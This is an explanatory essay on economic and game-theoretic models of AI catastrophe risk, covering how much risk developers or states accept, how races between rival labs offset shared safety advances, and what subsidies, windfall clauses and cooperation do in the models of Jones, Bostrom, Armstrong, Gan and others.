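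With logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, without limit. Consumption must grow about 55-fold before the value of life reaches 10, which takes 40 years and carries a one-in-three risk of extinction. With a more sharply curved utility function (γ = 2), well-being approaches a ceiling, and the value of life reaches 10 after consumption rises 57 percent. That takes four and a half years and carries a 4 percent risk. At γ = 3, the accepted risk is 2 percent.

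The logarithmic version is Trammell's model in different units, with k = 6 and S equal to the ratio of growth to danger, so it shows how the accepted risk changes as AI becomes safer. The first two rows of the table below are Jones's results, and the others apply his formula to lower levels of danger.

| Extinction risk per year of use | Total risk accepted, logarithmic utility | Total risk accepted, γ = 2 |
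|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0 (AI not used) | 0 (AI not used) |
| 1% | 33% | 4% |
| 0.5% | 50% | 5% |
| 0.25% | 57% | 4% |
| 0.1% | 61% | 3% |

In both columns, as in Trammell's model with a positive k, the first safety improvement raises total risk. With logarithmic utility, society keeps using AI for longer as safety improves further, and total risk continues to rise. With γ = 2, people soon have most of what consumption can give them, and further safety improvements eventually lower the risk. Jones calls his 1 and 2 percent figures "completely made up", so the pattern is more informative than the levels.

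In his second model, society decides once whether to adopt an AI that carries a one-time risk of killing everyone. It should adopt the AI if the risk is below 1 − U₀/U₁, where U₀ is welfare without AI and U₁ is welfare if AI succeeds. This is the break-even formula again, with G = U₁ − U₀ and L = U₀. He assumes that without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and people live for 100 years on average.

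| What successful AI brings | Near-logarithmic | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| 10% growth and lives twice as long | 57% | 29.0% | 26.5% |
| Infinite consumption | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Infinite consumption and lives twice as long | 95% | 30.4% | 26.9% |

At γ = 2, infinite wealth raises the acceptable risk by only about two percentage points over fast growth, while doubling the length of life raises it by 24 points. This is because each increase in consumption adds less to well-being than the last, while an extra year of life is worth about as much as a year lost to extinction.

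Caring more about the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. When Jones discounts the future less, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption at γ = 2 falls from 7 to 3 percent if lifespans stay the same. If lifespans double, it rises from 30 to 91 percent, because many future people would also live longer. Jones acknowledges that his method treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. Counting extinction as worse, as many people do, would lower all these figures.

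### Bostrom on when to launch

For people alive today, Bostrom treats longer life as the main prize of superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans). Without superintelligence, they have an average of 40 years left. With it, he assumes that medicine could keep everyone's chance of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, G is 1,360 years and L is 40, so launching increases life expectancy at any risk below 97 percent. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

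He then lets people wait while safety research lowers the risk. Waiting has a cost, because people go on dying of ordinary causes. At the best moment to launch, the two effects balance, and his formula for the launch date implies that

Risk at launch = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

where m₀ is the yearly death rate now (2.5 percent), m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (0.07 percent), and r is the rate at which safety research reduces the risk.

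| Yearly fall in risk | Wait if risk starts at 50% | Wait if risk starts at 80% | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 14.3 years | 50% or 69% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 1% |

The starting risk does not appear in the formula. If waiting is worthwhile at all, a lower starting risk brings the launch forward and leaves the risk at launch unchanged. Suppose the risk starts at 80 percent and falls by 10 percent a year. If a discovery halves the starting risk to 40 percent, the best launch date moves from 13.8 years away to about 7.3, and the risk at launch is still 19 percent. The earlier launch fully offsets the reduction in risk, even though nobody in the model has a risk target. People still benefit, because fewer die while waiting.

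By contrast, a lasting increase in the pace of safety research lowers the risk at launch, because each year of waiting then yields more safety progress. If Bostrom's model is a fair guide, research that speeds up later safety work is harder to offset with an earlier launch than a single technique of the same immediate value.

Bostrom also tried a version that discounts the future, assumes a better quality of life after success and includes some risk aversion. The risk at launch was again about 20 percent when safety improved by 10 percent a year, and about 4 percent when it improved by 50 percent a year. He expects safety to improve fastest once researchers can study a finished system, so he favours reaching that point quickly and then pausing for a few months or years before full deployment. But he does not think his models alone justify any particular policy.

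Most of the objections concern what Bostrom left out of L. In a comment under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit argued that people want things the calculation omits, such as happy lives for their children and a world that does not end. Bostrom replied that he doesn't think ethics is only about the interests of existing people, and that he was studying one part of a larger question.

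Another commenter assumed that people would give up 10 percent of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. If the risk starts at 50 percent and safety improves by 10 percent a year, this fairly small concern for future people extends the wait from 9.4 years to almost 20 and cuts the risk at launch by about two thirds, from 19 percent to about 6 percent.

Other commenters pointed out that medicine might extend lives without superintelligence, which would give people more to lose by launching early. Bostrom agreed that such progress would justify waiting longer. Some commenters worried about outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude, which would also increase L. One noted that the 97 percent calculation would equally justify killing 97 percent of people outright so that the rest could live 1,400 years.

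Häggström objected that Bostrom never mentions consent, and argued that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a risk. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites polling in which 64 percent of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. That view is hard to reconcile with accepting a break-even risk near 97 percent, or even 19 percent.

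### Larger prizes and secured wealth

Getting richer can make someone more cautious, because it gives them more to lose. In Jones's first model with γ = 2, a person with average US consumption accepts a 4 percent risk. By the same formula, someone with half that consumption would accept about 11 percent, and someone with twice as much would not want to use the AI. Bostrom similarly concludes that people who are comfortable and secure should prefer a later launch than people who are old, ill or poor.

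The same applies to companies. The company in the earlier example had $1 trillion to lose and $200 billion to gain, and broke even at a 17 percent risk. If it were worth only $100 billion, it would break even at 67 percent.

The prize and the wealth at stake have become very large. In September, Mills (2026) reported in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public at valuations of several trillion dollars and faced pressure to justify those valuations with steadily better models. Goldman Sachs expected companies to spend more than $7 trillion on scaling AI over five years.

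A high valuation can count toward either G or L. Suppose a catastrophe would destroy a company worth $2 trillion. If $1.5 trillion of that value depends on releasing the next model, then G = 1.5, L = 0.5 and the break-even risk is 75 percent. If $1.5 trillion instead comes from products the company already sells, G and L swap and the break-even risk is 25 percent. The pressure Mills describes suggests that much of the value depends on future models, but her report doesn't include a breakdown.

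Investment also has an ambiguous effect on the risk a developer accepts. Holding a model back doesn't recover money already spent on data centres, so that spending alone gives a company no reason to accept more risk. Debt can, because if a company would go bankrupt without revenue from its next model, its shareholders have little to lose by releasing it.

Mills notes that people who expect AI to be safe, including President Trump, point to civil or criminal liability as a reason for companies to be careful. A higher valuation strengthens the incentive from civil liability, since a richer company can pay more in damages. But damages can't exceed what the company owns, while criminal penalties could apply to its leaders personally.

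Leaders of the largest developers already have more money than they could spend. At γ = 2, Jones's first model implies that they should avoid AI risk entirely, yet they continue to build. They may think the danger is well below 1 percent a year, hope for much longer lives, value status more than consumption, or expect a rival to go ahead anyway, and we can't infer which from their wealth alone.

The evidence from 2026 shows that the stakes are high, but not how much risk anyone accepts because of them. Mills reports incentives as insiders and critics see them, and doesn't compare release decisions. A proper test would compare how one developer treated similarly dangerous models before and after its valuation rose. Even that would be hard to interpret, because models became more capable and competition changed over the same period.

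## How rivals respond when a safety technique is shared

Safety researchers usually publish their results, so a new technique reaches every developer at about the same time. Each developer then has to consider what its rivals will do with the technique as well as what it wants for itself. In some models of such races, rivals keep the whole safety gain, while in others they trade all of it for performance or end up in more danger than before. The outcome depends largely on what the technique does and how badly each side wants to beat the other.

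### A race that rewards cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

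A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival wins safely, a team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards that rival. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, which are 0.8 and 0.6, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chose complete safety, the laggard could overtake it with a safety level just under 0.8. That win would be worth almost 0.8 to the laggard, against 0.5 for letting the leader win. The leader therefore has to lower its own safety level until the laggard would no longer gain by overtaking it.

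If Δ is the gap in capability, the laggard can overtake a leader with safety s only by going just below s − Δ. That gives it s − Δ, while losing gives it (1 − e) × s. The two are equal when

s = Δ/e

Here the gap is 0.2, so the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 percent. Both teams would prefer a safer race, but the leader can't take more care without losing.

To find the average risk, the model draws each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. For n teams that know each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster is

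1 − μ / (e × (n + 1))

as long as μ is no greater than e. With e = 1 and μ = 1, this comes to 67 percent for two teams and 83 percent for five.

### Cheaper care and safer shortcuts

A technique can reduce how much speed a team gives up for each unit of safety. If κ is that amount, the score becomes c − κs and the leader's safety becomes Δ/(κe), up to a maximum of 1. Halving κ in the example doubles the leader's safety from 0.4 to 0.8 and cuts the risk from 60 to 20 percent. The leader gives up 0.4 of its score both before and after, so it takes the whole gain as safety and the offset is zero.

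Halving the price of care has the same effect on risk as doubling μ. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, interpret μ in a similar way, as the difficulty of developing the AI relative to the difficulty of making it fully safe. The average risk for two teams with e = 1 falls whatever the teams know about each other:

| What each team knows | Risk at μ = 1 | Risk after care becomes half as costly |
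|---|---|---|
| No team's capability, including its own | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 33% |
| Both capabilities | 67% | 42% |

A technique might instead make it less dangerous to skip precautions, while the precautions slow a team down as much as before. Suppose a monitoring tool prevents half of all disasters, however careful the team was. In the example, the risk would fall from 60 to 30 percent if the leader kept its safety level at 0.4. But the tool also makes it less dangerous for the laggard to win by cutting corners, so the leader now has to reduce its safety level to 0.2, where the laggard can't overtake it even by taking no precautions. The risk ends up at 40 percent, which means the leader's response offsets one third of the 30-point reduction.

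With less enmity, the same tool makes the race more dangerous:

| | Risk at enmity 0.5 | Risk at enmity 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| No new technique | 60% | 20% |
| Care costs half as much | 20% | 0% |
| Skipping care is half as dangerous | 40% | 40% |

At an enmity of 0.25, the laggard had little reason to gamble before the tool, so the leader could be careful. The tool makes gambling attractive to the laggard, so the leader gives up most of its care. The second and third rows extend the 2013 model, which does not include new safety techniques, but the reasoning about the laggard is the same.

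The rule that the highest score always wins exaggerates the reward for a small shortcut. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, use a rule in which a higher score only makes winning more likely. Team 1 beats team 2 with probability

exp(m × k₁) / (exp(m × k₁) + exp(m × k₂))

where k₁ and k₂ are their scores and m is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.2 wins 73 percent of the time at m = 5 and 98 percent of the time at m = 20. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a team gains more by cutting corners.

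Nuclear weapons are one of their historical examples. American, German and Soviet physicists published important work on fission while it was still unclear whether anyone could build a bomb. Secrecy and haste came later, as success began to look likely. That fits the model, but the war was also increasing enmity in those years, so the example can't separate the effect of enmity from the effect of likely success.

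Dafoe describes competitive pressure as how much a competitor's chance of winning rises when it invests more in winning. There is no pressure when one side is so far ahead that effort makes no difference, and the pressure can be strong when the two are close. If so, developers are most likely to use a shared safety technique to move faster when the leaders are nearly level.

### The safety-performance tradeoff model

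In the race above, capability is fixed and a team decides only how much care to take. In the safety-performance tradeoff model of Trager, Bova, Emery-Xu, Stafford and Dafoe, firms can respond to a safety advance by building stronger systems. The model starts from a curve showing the highest performance available at each level of safety. A firm that accepts more risk can build a stronger system, which is worth more if no disaster happens.

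A safety advance makes a system of a given performance safer, but it also lets firms reach levels of performance that used to be too dangerous. If one firm moves to a stronger system, the others have to follow or fall behind. According to Modeling Cooperation, this competition can cancel the whole safety gain.

A simpler example with two identical firms shows how. A system with performance p is safe with probability exp(−dp), where d is the danger added by each unit of performance. A firm's chance of winning is its share of the two firms' total performance, and it gets 1 if it wins with a safe system and 0 otherwise. It therefore chooses p₁ to maximise

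p₁ / (p₁ + p₂) × exp(−d × p₁)

The first firm's best choice of performance, p₁, satisfies 1/p₁ − 1/(p₁ + p₂) = d. Since the firms are identical, both choose p = 1/(2d), and the winner's system is safe with probability exp(−1/2), or 61 percent, whatever the value of d. A technique that halves d leads both firms to double their performance.

This continues until they reach the performance boundary. With the boundary at p = 10, the results are:

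| Danger per unit of performance | Performance chosen | Chance that the winner's system is safe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 5 | 61% |
| 0.05 | 10 (the boundary) | 61% |
| 0.025 | 10 | 78% |
| 0.01 | 10 | 90% |

The web app produces the same general pattern. Small safety advances don't affect total safety, which rises only once high performance is safe enough for firms to reach the boundary.

Trammell's single developer also uses safety work to build a more capable system, but it ends up better off by its own standards. The two firms here are no better off, because each builds a stronger system only to keep up with the other and still has an even chance of winning and the same chance of disaster. In the full model, a stronger system is also valuable in itself, so some of the gain remains as better products.

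According to Modeling Cooperation, even a company already at the boundary might offset some of a safety gain, because safety research could lead to new technologies that move the boundary outwards. It would probably offset less than a company far from the boundary.

### Who gets the technique, and where it works

Modeling Cooperation lists three situations in which more safety research can still reduce risk.

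An advance that does not scale with performance reduces risk because firms can't carry it over to stronger systems. In the two-firm example with d = 0.10, suppose a technique halves the danger only for systems up to the current performance of 5. Both firms would lose the benefit if they moved to a stronger system, so they stay where they are and the chance of a safe outcome rises from 61 to 78 percent. Narrow techniques did better than broad ones for a single developer for the same reason.

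Giving an advance only to the leader can also help. If one of two equal firms gets a technique that makes its systems ten times safer per unit of performance, and the boundary is far away, the chance of a safe outcome rises from 61 to 71 percent. The firm without the technique becomes more reckless, and the risk from its system rises from 39 to 53 percent, but it wins only about a quarter of the time. If both firms get the technique, the chance of a safe outcome stays at 61 percent.

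*Information in risky technology races* similarly suggests sharing safety knowledge with the leader, but it considers races in which the losers can cause a disaster too. It also warns against relying heavily on any specific model, including its own. A technique kept inside one company would also be harder for outsiders to check, a drawback these models leave out.

When the leader is already at the performance boundary, helping the laggard can reduce risk because the leader cannot respond with a stronger system. The effect depends on the size of the help. Suppose the leader's danger per unit is 0.01, the laggard's is 0.10, and the boundary is 10 for both. The chance of a safe outcome is then 77 percent. Halving the laggard's danger per unit lowers that chance to 76 percent, because the laggard catches up and wins more often with a system that is still more dangerous than the leader's. Cutting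 the laggard's danger per unit to 0.02 raises the chance to 86 percent.

In the model, a safety advance can also increase total risk, but only if the advance works at every level of performance and a particular formula decides who wins. Modeling Cooperation calls both assumptions restrictive and considers the result "highly unlikely to apply in practice".

That judgement is reasonable for this model, but safety advances may still backfire in other settings. The single developer in Trammell's model could end up with more risk even with no rivals. Some members of the same research group also found that backfiring is normal in another kind of race.

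### Races between states

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, model two states competing for a military or political advantage. Each state's knowledge of a technology rises through three levels over time, partly by chance. A state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. A state that reaches the third level can deploy the technology without risk. The winner's payoff is 0, the loser's is −e, and a disaster gives both states −1, where e again stands for enmity.

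Making the most powerful version safer reduces the chance that each use causes a disaster, but it may also lead states that were holding that version back to deploy it. The table uses one of the paper's settings, in which enmity is 0.3, one state starts a level ahead, and the weaker version carries a 5 percent risk. The last column is derived from the model's rules.

| Risk each time a state deploys its most powerful version | What the states do | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
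|---|---|---|
| 22% | Both wait. If the laggard catches up, both deploy the weaker version. | 4% |
| 18% | The leader deploys the weaker version and the laggard waits. If the laggard catches up, both deploy their most powerful version. | 9% |
| 16% | Both deploy their most powerful version immediately. | 17% |
| 6% | Both deploy their most powerful version immediately. | 6% |

Reducing the technology's risk from 22 to 16 percent makes the race about four times as dangerous. Further reductions make the race less dangerous, since the states have already given up all restraint, but even at 6 percent it is more dangerous than when they were waiting.

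The sudden jumps occur partly because the model gives states only a few versions to choose from. A state with many to choose from would presumably change its behaviour more gradually. On the other hand, where the model allows several outcomes, Stafford and colleagues report the one with the least risk, and real states might fail to coordinate on it.

Safety improvements are more likely to help when enmity is high, because hostile states are already willing to deploy their most powerful technology. Similarly, the monitoring tool in the first race reduced risk between hostile teams and increased it between friendlier ones. Even so, greater enmity never lowers the overall risk in the model, and often raises it.

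Agreements that reduce enmity may therefore be more dependable than a technique whose effect depends on who is racing. Bova and colleagues study a windfall clause, under which developers promise to donate part of any enormous profits from AI. Losing matters less under such a clause because the winner keeps less. If the two teams in the first example pledged half the prize to causes that both valued as much as winning it themselves, their effective enmity would fall from 0.5 to 0.25 and the risk from 60 to 20 percent. The clause works only if the losers trust the winner to pay, and a company powerful enough to earn such profits might also be able to avoid paying.

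Stafford and colleagues suggest that weapons researchers should sometimes wait to share safety results until they can reduce the danger substantially. Their example is autonomous weapons, which major powers have been reluctant to field without human control. A partial safety improvement could persuade governments to deploy these weapons while serious risks remain. In other cases, researchers might do more good by making a less powerful version of a weapon safer, so that states choose it over the more powerful one.

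To follow this advice, a researcher needs to know roughly where a technology falls in the table. One who mistakes a 16 percent risk for 22 percent would hold back a technique that could have saved lives.

### Cheaper computing power and subsidies

Governments can also change a race by making computing power cheaper or more expensive. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* gives each firm a budget of computing power to divide between performance and safety:

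Performance: p = B × (computing power for performance)^β

Safety: s = A × (computing power for safety)^α × p^(−θ)

A and B measure how productive each kind of spending is, and α and β measure how fast the returns grow. θ measures how much harder it becomes to make a system safe as its performance rises. A firm avoids causing a disaster with probability s/(1 + s).

If a firm doubles both kinds of spending, s changes by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). For example, if α and β are both 0.5 and θ is 2, s falls by 29 percent. A firm that had a 90 percent chance of avoiding disaster then has an 86 percent chance, despite spending twice as much on safety. This is why a higher price for computing power makes identical firms safer when θ is greater than α/β and less safe when θ is smaller.

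A small subsidy to one firm can make the race more dangerous, but a large enough one brings the chance of disaster close to zero, because rivals can no longer compete and the subsidised firm can afford to concentrate on safety. This assumes the firm cares only about winning. If it also values stronger AI for its own sake, it may spend some of the subsidy on performance even after its rivals have dropped out.

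Helping the more cautious firm can reduce safety. If a firm is cautious because it thinks safety is hard to achieve, subsidising it improves safety when its rival is far more complacent and only the winner of the race can cause a disaster. When the two firms' beliefs are closer together, the subsidy often makes a disaster more likely.

If a firm is cautious because it expects a disaster to harm it more, it is often better to subsidise its less cautious rival. The less cautious firm responds more strongly to pressure, so it would give up more safety than the cautious firm if it fell behind. These findings are patterns seen in many combinations of numbers tested on a computer, not proofs, because the model is too complicated to solve exactly.

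### When only cautious developers adopt a standard

Safety research can make AI safer or reduce the cost of precautions. It can also show that developers need additional safeguards, which take time and money. *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy*, a 2026 forum post, argues that without regulation only cautious developers will adopt such safeguards. P(doom) is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.

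According to the post, extra safeguards slow cautious developers, while reckless ones carry on as before. Developers with stronger models then attract more investment and can use those models to speed up their own research, so a small lead grows. Eventually the most reckless companies pull ahead, and the cautious ones lose their influence.

This is the reverse of risk compensation, because safety research slows cautious developers down instead of speeding them up. Both effects are possible, depending on the research. A better way to block misuse might allow an earlier release, while a new test for dangerous behaviour might delay one.

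The Armstrong model can be used to check the argument. Suppose a cautious team has a capability of 0.8 and a safety level of 0.4, for a score of 0.4. A reckless team has a capability of 0.6 and keeps its safety level at 0.3, for a score of 0.3. The cautious team wins, and the risk is 60 percent. If the cautious team then adopts a standard that raises its safety level to 0.6, and its score falls by the same 0.2, to 0.2, the reckless team wins and the risk rises to 70 percent. But if the standard lowers the cautious team's score by only 0.05, that team still wins and the risk falls to 40 percent. The argument therefore holds only when the standard lowers the cautious team's score by more than its lead, or slows the team enough for the lead to disappear over time.

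The post describes the link between caution and slower progress as perhaps the weakest premise, and lists several ways it could fail. Safety testing might become cheap, or a reckless company might suffer a failure that sets it back further than the safeguards would have. Investors and business customers might also prefer safer companies. The post argues that investors probably don't, because if they did, they would be funding much more safety work and pushing for stronger rules. It adds that businesses worry about problems such as leaked data, which may have little to do with catastrophic risk.

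*AI safety has 12 months left*, an opinion piece, also argues that the safety movement failed to present safety as something businesses would pay extra for, and that companies came to see it as a cost. Neither piece measures how much a particular safeguard slowed a company.

The post's main example of how caution can lose a company customers is the US government's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, which stopped federal contractors from using its products. But the post links the dispute to contracts that a cautious company might refuse on safety grounds, rather than to a safeguard that outside researchers had recommended. The post also acknowledges that the leading developers had similar capabilities despite their different attitudes to safety, so the capability gap it predicts had not yet appeared.

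Replies under the post mostly supported its conclusion. One commenter, who had read the premises and skimmed the rest, thought people favour technical research because it interests them rather than because it is the best way to reduce risk. Another agreed that the movement attracts technical people who may underrate policy work. Neither challenged the premises, so the author raised the most serious objections.

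One of these objections is that even the worst companies might adopt enough outside research to become safer than the typical company would be without it. Under the tradeoff model, this objection matters more than the post suggests. A reckless company already at its performance boundary would keep the whole safety gain from any technique it adopted. The main obstacle would then be its reluctance to take on the burden of adoption, which is a reason to work on safeguards that are easy enough for reckless companies to adopt voluntarily. For more burdensome safeguards, a more plausible remedy is the post's own proposal of rules that require every developer to adopt them, so that cautious developers don't fall behind.

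## How much of the speed comes from competition

A developer may move fast because it is content with the risk, or because it dislikes the risk but fears losing to a rival more. The first kind would turn safety gains into speed even without rivals, while the second might slow down if its rivals did too. Outsiders can't easily tell them apart, since both release dangerous systems early.

### Gan's racing model

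In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) tries to estimate how much competition speeds up AI development. His model covers a takeoff period, which begins when AI can do the engineering work of machine learning and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each choose what share of their computing power to use for capability research, and a larger share gets a lab to the end of the period sooner. Safety research gets a fixed 5 percent, and the rest goes to serving customers.

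The danger consists of state hazard, which grows with time spent at a capability level, and step hazard, which comes with each advance to a higher level. Safety research produces knowledge that reduces both. A slower lab therefore knows more about safety when it reaches each dangerous level, but it also spends longer there.

A catastrophe at any lab destroys the business of all three. If none happens, the labs compete for a prize worth half of the industry's total value. A lab that arrives a year before two rivals who are tied with each other wins 55 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time when all three arrive together.

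When the three labs race, each spends 50 percent of its computing power on capability research, the takeoff lasts 18 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. Gan compares this with a common rule that sets one research share for all three labs to maximise their joint expected value. Under that rule, the takeoff lasts 69 months and the chance of catastrophe is 5.8 percent.

The labs don't slow down by themselves because each ignores the danger it creates for its rivals. If one lab arrives a month earlier, the added danger lowers its expected value by 2.75 percent. It gains 0.25 percent by collecting its profits sooner and 2.5 percent from better odds of winning the prize, so it breaks even. But the same danger also lowers each rival's expected value by 2.75 percent. If all three labs arrive a month earlier, the danger lowers each lab's expected value by 8.25 percent, and each gains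 only 0.25 percent because nobody's odds have changed.

Gan removes the two causes of racing, the prize for speed and the ignored losses, one at a time:

| What each lab takes into account | Research share | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own losses and the prize for speed (racing) | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Every lab's losses and the prize for speed | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
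| Its own losses, with no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Every lab's losses, with no prize for speed (common rule) | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The 37-month figure comes from Gan's formula for arrival dates. Removing the prize for speed first closes 91 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. Removing it after the other cause closes only 39 percent, and the two average 65 percent. The order matters because each cause strengthens the other.

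A research share of 0.06 percent is close to a complete halt, and progress then comes mostly from growth in computing power. If the common rule may delay arrival by at most 12 months, the takeoff lasts 30 months and the risk is 47 percent.

### What the model assumes about competition

These numbers describe a scenario. Gan took the 18 months, the 75 percent and the three companies from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He assumed the size of the prize, the discount rate and the 50 percent research share. He then set how strongly the prize depends on speed so that racing labs would pick that share.

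The prize therefore had to account for any speed that impatience and ignored losses could not explain. We can use the model to work out how strong competition would have to be to produce such a race, but not whether competition is the real cause.

Developers may instead be moving fast because they think the danger is small. Every lab in the model knows the true risk and treats a catastrophe as the loss of its whole business. Gan finds that if the risk at full speed is below about 12 percent, labs would spend more than half of their computing power on capability research even if speed didn't improve their chances of winning. He cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the risk are 5 to 10 percent, although those estimates don't assume a full-speed takeoff. Developers who shared that view could race without much fear of losing their business to a catastrophe.

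Gan also runs the model with a 25 percent risk at full speed. The common rule then reduces the risk to 3.8 percent, and the takeoff lasts about 48 months by his formula. Removing the prize for speed closes 69 percent of the gap if it is removed first and 20 percent if it is removed second, an average of 44 percent. At this lower full-speed risk, the losses that labs ignore explain more of the gap than the prize does.

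### How much of a safety gain the race uses up

Gan then raises the share of computing power that every lab uses for safety from 5 to 25 percent and lets the labs choose their speed again. The labs raise the share for capability research from 50 to 75 percent, which leaves nothing for customers, and the risk falls from 75 to 53.6 percent. Under the common rule, the same safety share gives a risk of 4.1 percent.

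Under Gan's formulas, the risk would have fallen to about 46 percent if the labs had kept capability research at 50 percent, a drop of 29 points. By going faster, the labs lose about 8 of those points, or roughly 26 percent of the safety gain. They might have offset more if they had not reached the limit of their computing power. But they also offset about a quarter of the gain with a safety share of 10 percent, where they stop well short of that limit.

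More productive safety research has a similar effect. In the cases Gan reports, racing labs offset between 26 and 34 percent of the safety gain by moving faster.

Labs under the common rule offset more of a safety improvement than racing labs do. If safety research becomes 25 percent more productive, the best common research share rises from 0.06 to 0.22 percent, and the risk falls from 5.8 to 4.9 percent. By the same formulas, the risk would have fallen to about 3.2 percent if the research share had not changed, so these labs offset almost two thirds of the improvement, compared with 26 percent for racing labs.

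Labs under the common rule hold back far more than the racing labs, so they have more room to speed up when the danger falls. They still end up much safer, with a risk of 4.9 percent compared with 66 percent for the racing labs. In this model, competition causes most of the danger, but labs would use safety gains to move faster even without competition.

### More firms, and races nobody wants

Gan's result depends on the number of labs. Two racing labs spend 11 percent of their computing power on capability research and run a 53 percent risk, while four spend 95 percent and run an 81 percent risk. Each lab brings its own computing power, so adding labs also increases the industry's total.

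*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion in a model where firms share a fixed pool of resources. The firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the chance of doom but delays AGI. When more firms share the pool, each puts a larger part of its resources into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

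They also find that above a critical number of firms, firms keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would harm a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

For example, suppose every firm loses 1,000 in a catastrophe, and a firm that wins safely gains 100. If a firm stays out, its rival still creates a 20 percent risk of catastrophe, so the firm expects to lose 200. If it joins, the risk rises to 22 percent, but it has an even chance of winning if there is no catastrophe. Its expected loss is then 220 − 39 = 181, so joining is the better choice, although the firm would prefer that nobody built AGI.

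A firm in that position accepts a 22 percent risk only because the alternative is 20 percent. Researchers therefore can't infer directly from a developer's releases how much risk it would choose without rivals.

Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. The extra resources can also make it safer if there are fewer firms than the critical number, but make it more dangerous if there are more. Dziuda therefore favours having fewer competitors and giving more support to those that remain.

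The researchers also expect a firm's rivals to slow down if it credibly promises to go slowly. Gan finds a weaker response. If one of his three labs cuts capability research to 0.06 percent, the other two cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The risk falls to 57 percent, and this drop is about a quarter of the one the common rule would bring.

### When rivals wait for safety research

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without a rule requiring it. Each firm can change its speed at any time, from a pause up to a maximum. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research, rises steadily but more slowly than a firm at maximum speed. Both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, but only while the leading firm is above the threshold.

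A firm earns more as its own capability rises and less as its rival's does. In one pattern of behaviour, racing, both firms always advance at full speed. In another, pacing, firms that are level at the threshold advance at the same speed as the threshold. If one firm is slightly ahead, it waits for the other to catch up.

A pattern is stable if neither firm would gain by departing from it. Let λ be the hazard above the threshold, g the pace of safety research as a fraction of the firms' maximum speed, α the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability, and β the rate at which it shrinks with its rival's. If λ is the same at every distance above the threshold, then

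- only racing is stable when λ < (1 − g)(α − β)
- both patterns are stable when λ lies between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α
- only pacing is stable when λ > (1 − g)α.

With α = 2 and β = 1, the limits are:

| Pace of safety research (g) | Only racing is stable | Both are stable | Only pacing is stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | λ below 0.5 | λ from 0.5 to 1.0 | λ above 1.0 |
| 0.9 | λ below 0.1 | λ from 0.1 to 0.2 | λ above 0.2 |

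Faster safety research can therefore end a race, because firms then give up less growth by staying at the threshold. At a hazard of 0.3, raising g from 0.5 to 0.9 changes the only stable outcome from racing to pacing.

A technique that makes exceeding the threshold less dangerous has the opposite effect. With g = 0.5, cutting the hazard from 1.2 to 0.4 turns safe pacing into a race. A researcher who wants to prevent a race would therefore do better here to raise the safe level of capability than to reduce the danger of exceeding it.

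Firms that pace use every safety advance to increase capability, as firms with a fixed risk target of zero would. They pace because it is profitable, and only while each expects the other to pace too. In the middle range, both firms would prefer pacing, but a firm that slows down alone loses its lead to a rival that keeps racing. Firms that start too far above the threshold also keep racing, because they would lose too much by waiting for safety research to catch up.

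### An experiment with people

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online to play companies in a two-player race. They analysed the choices of 338 participants. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also paid more in every round:

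| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player chooses Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

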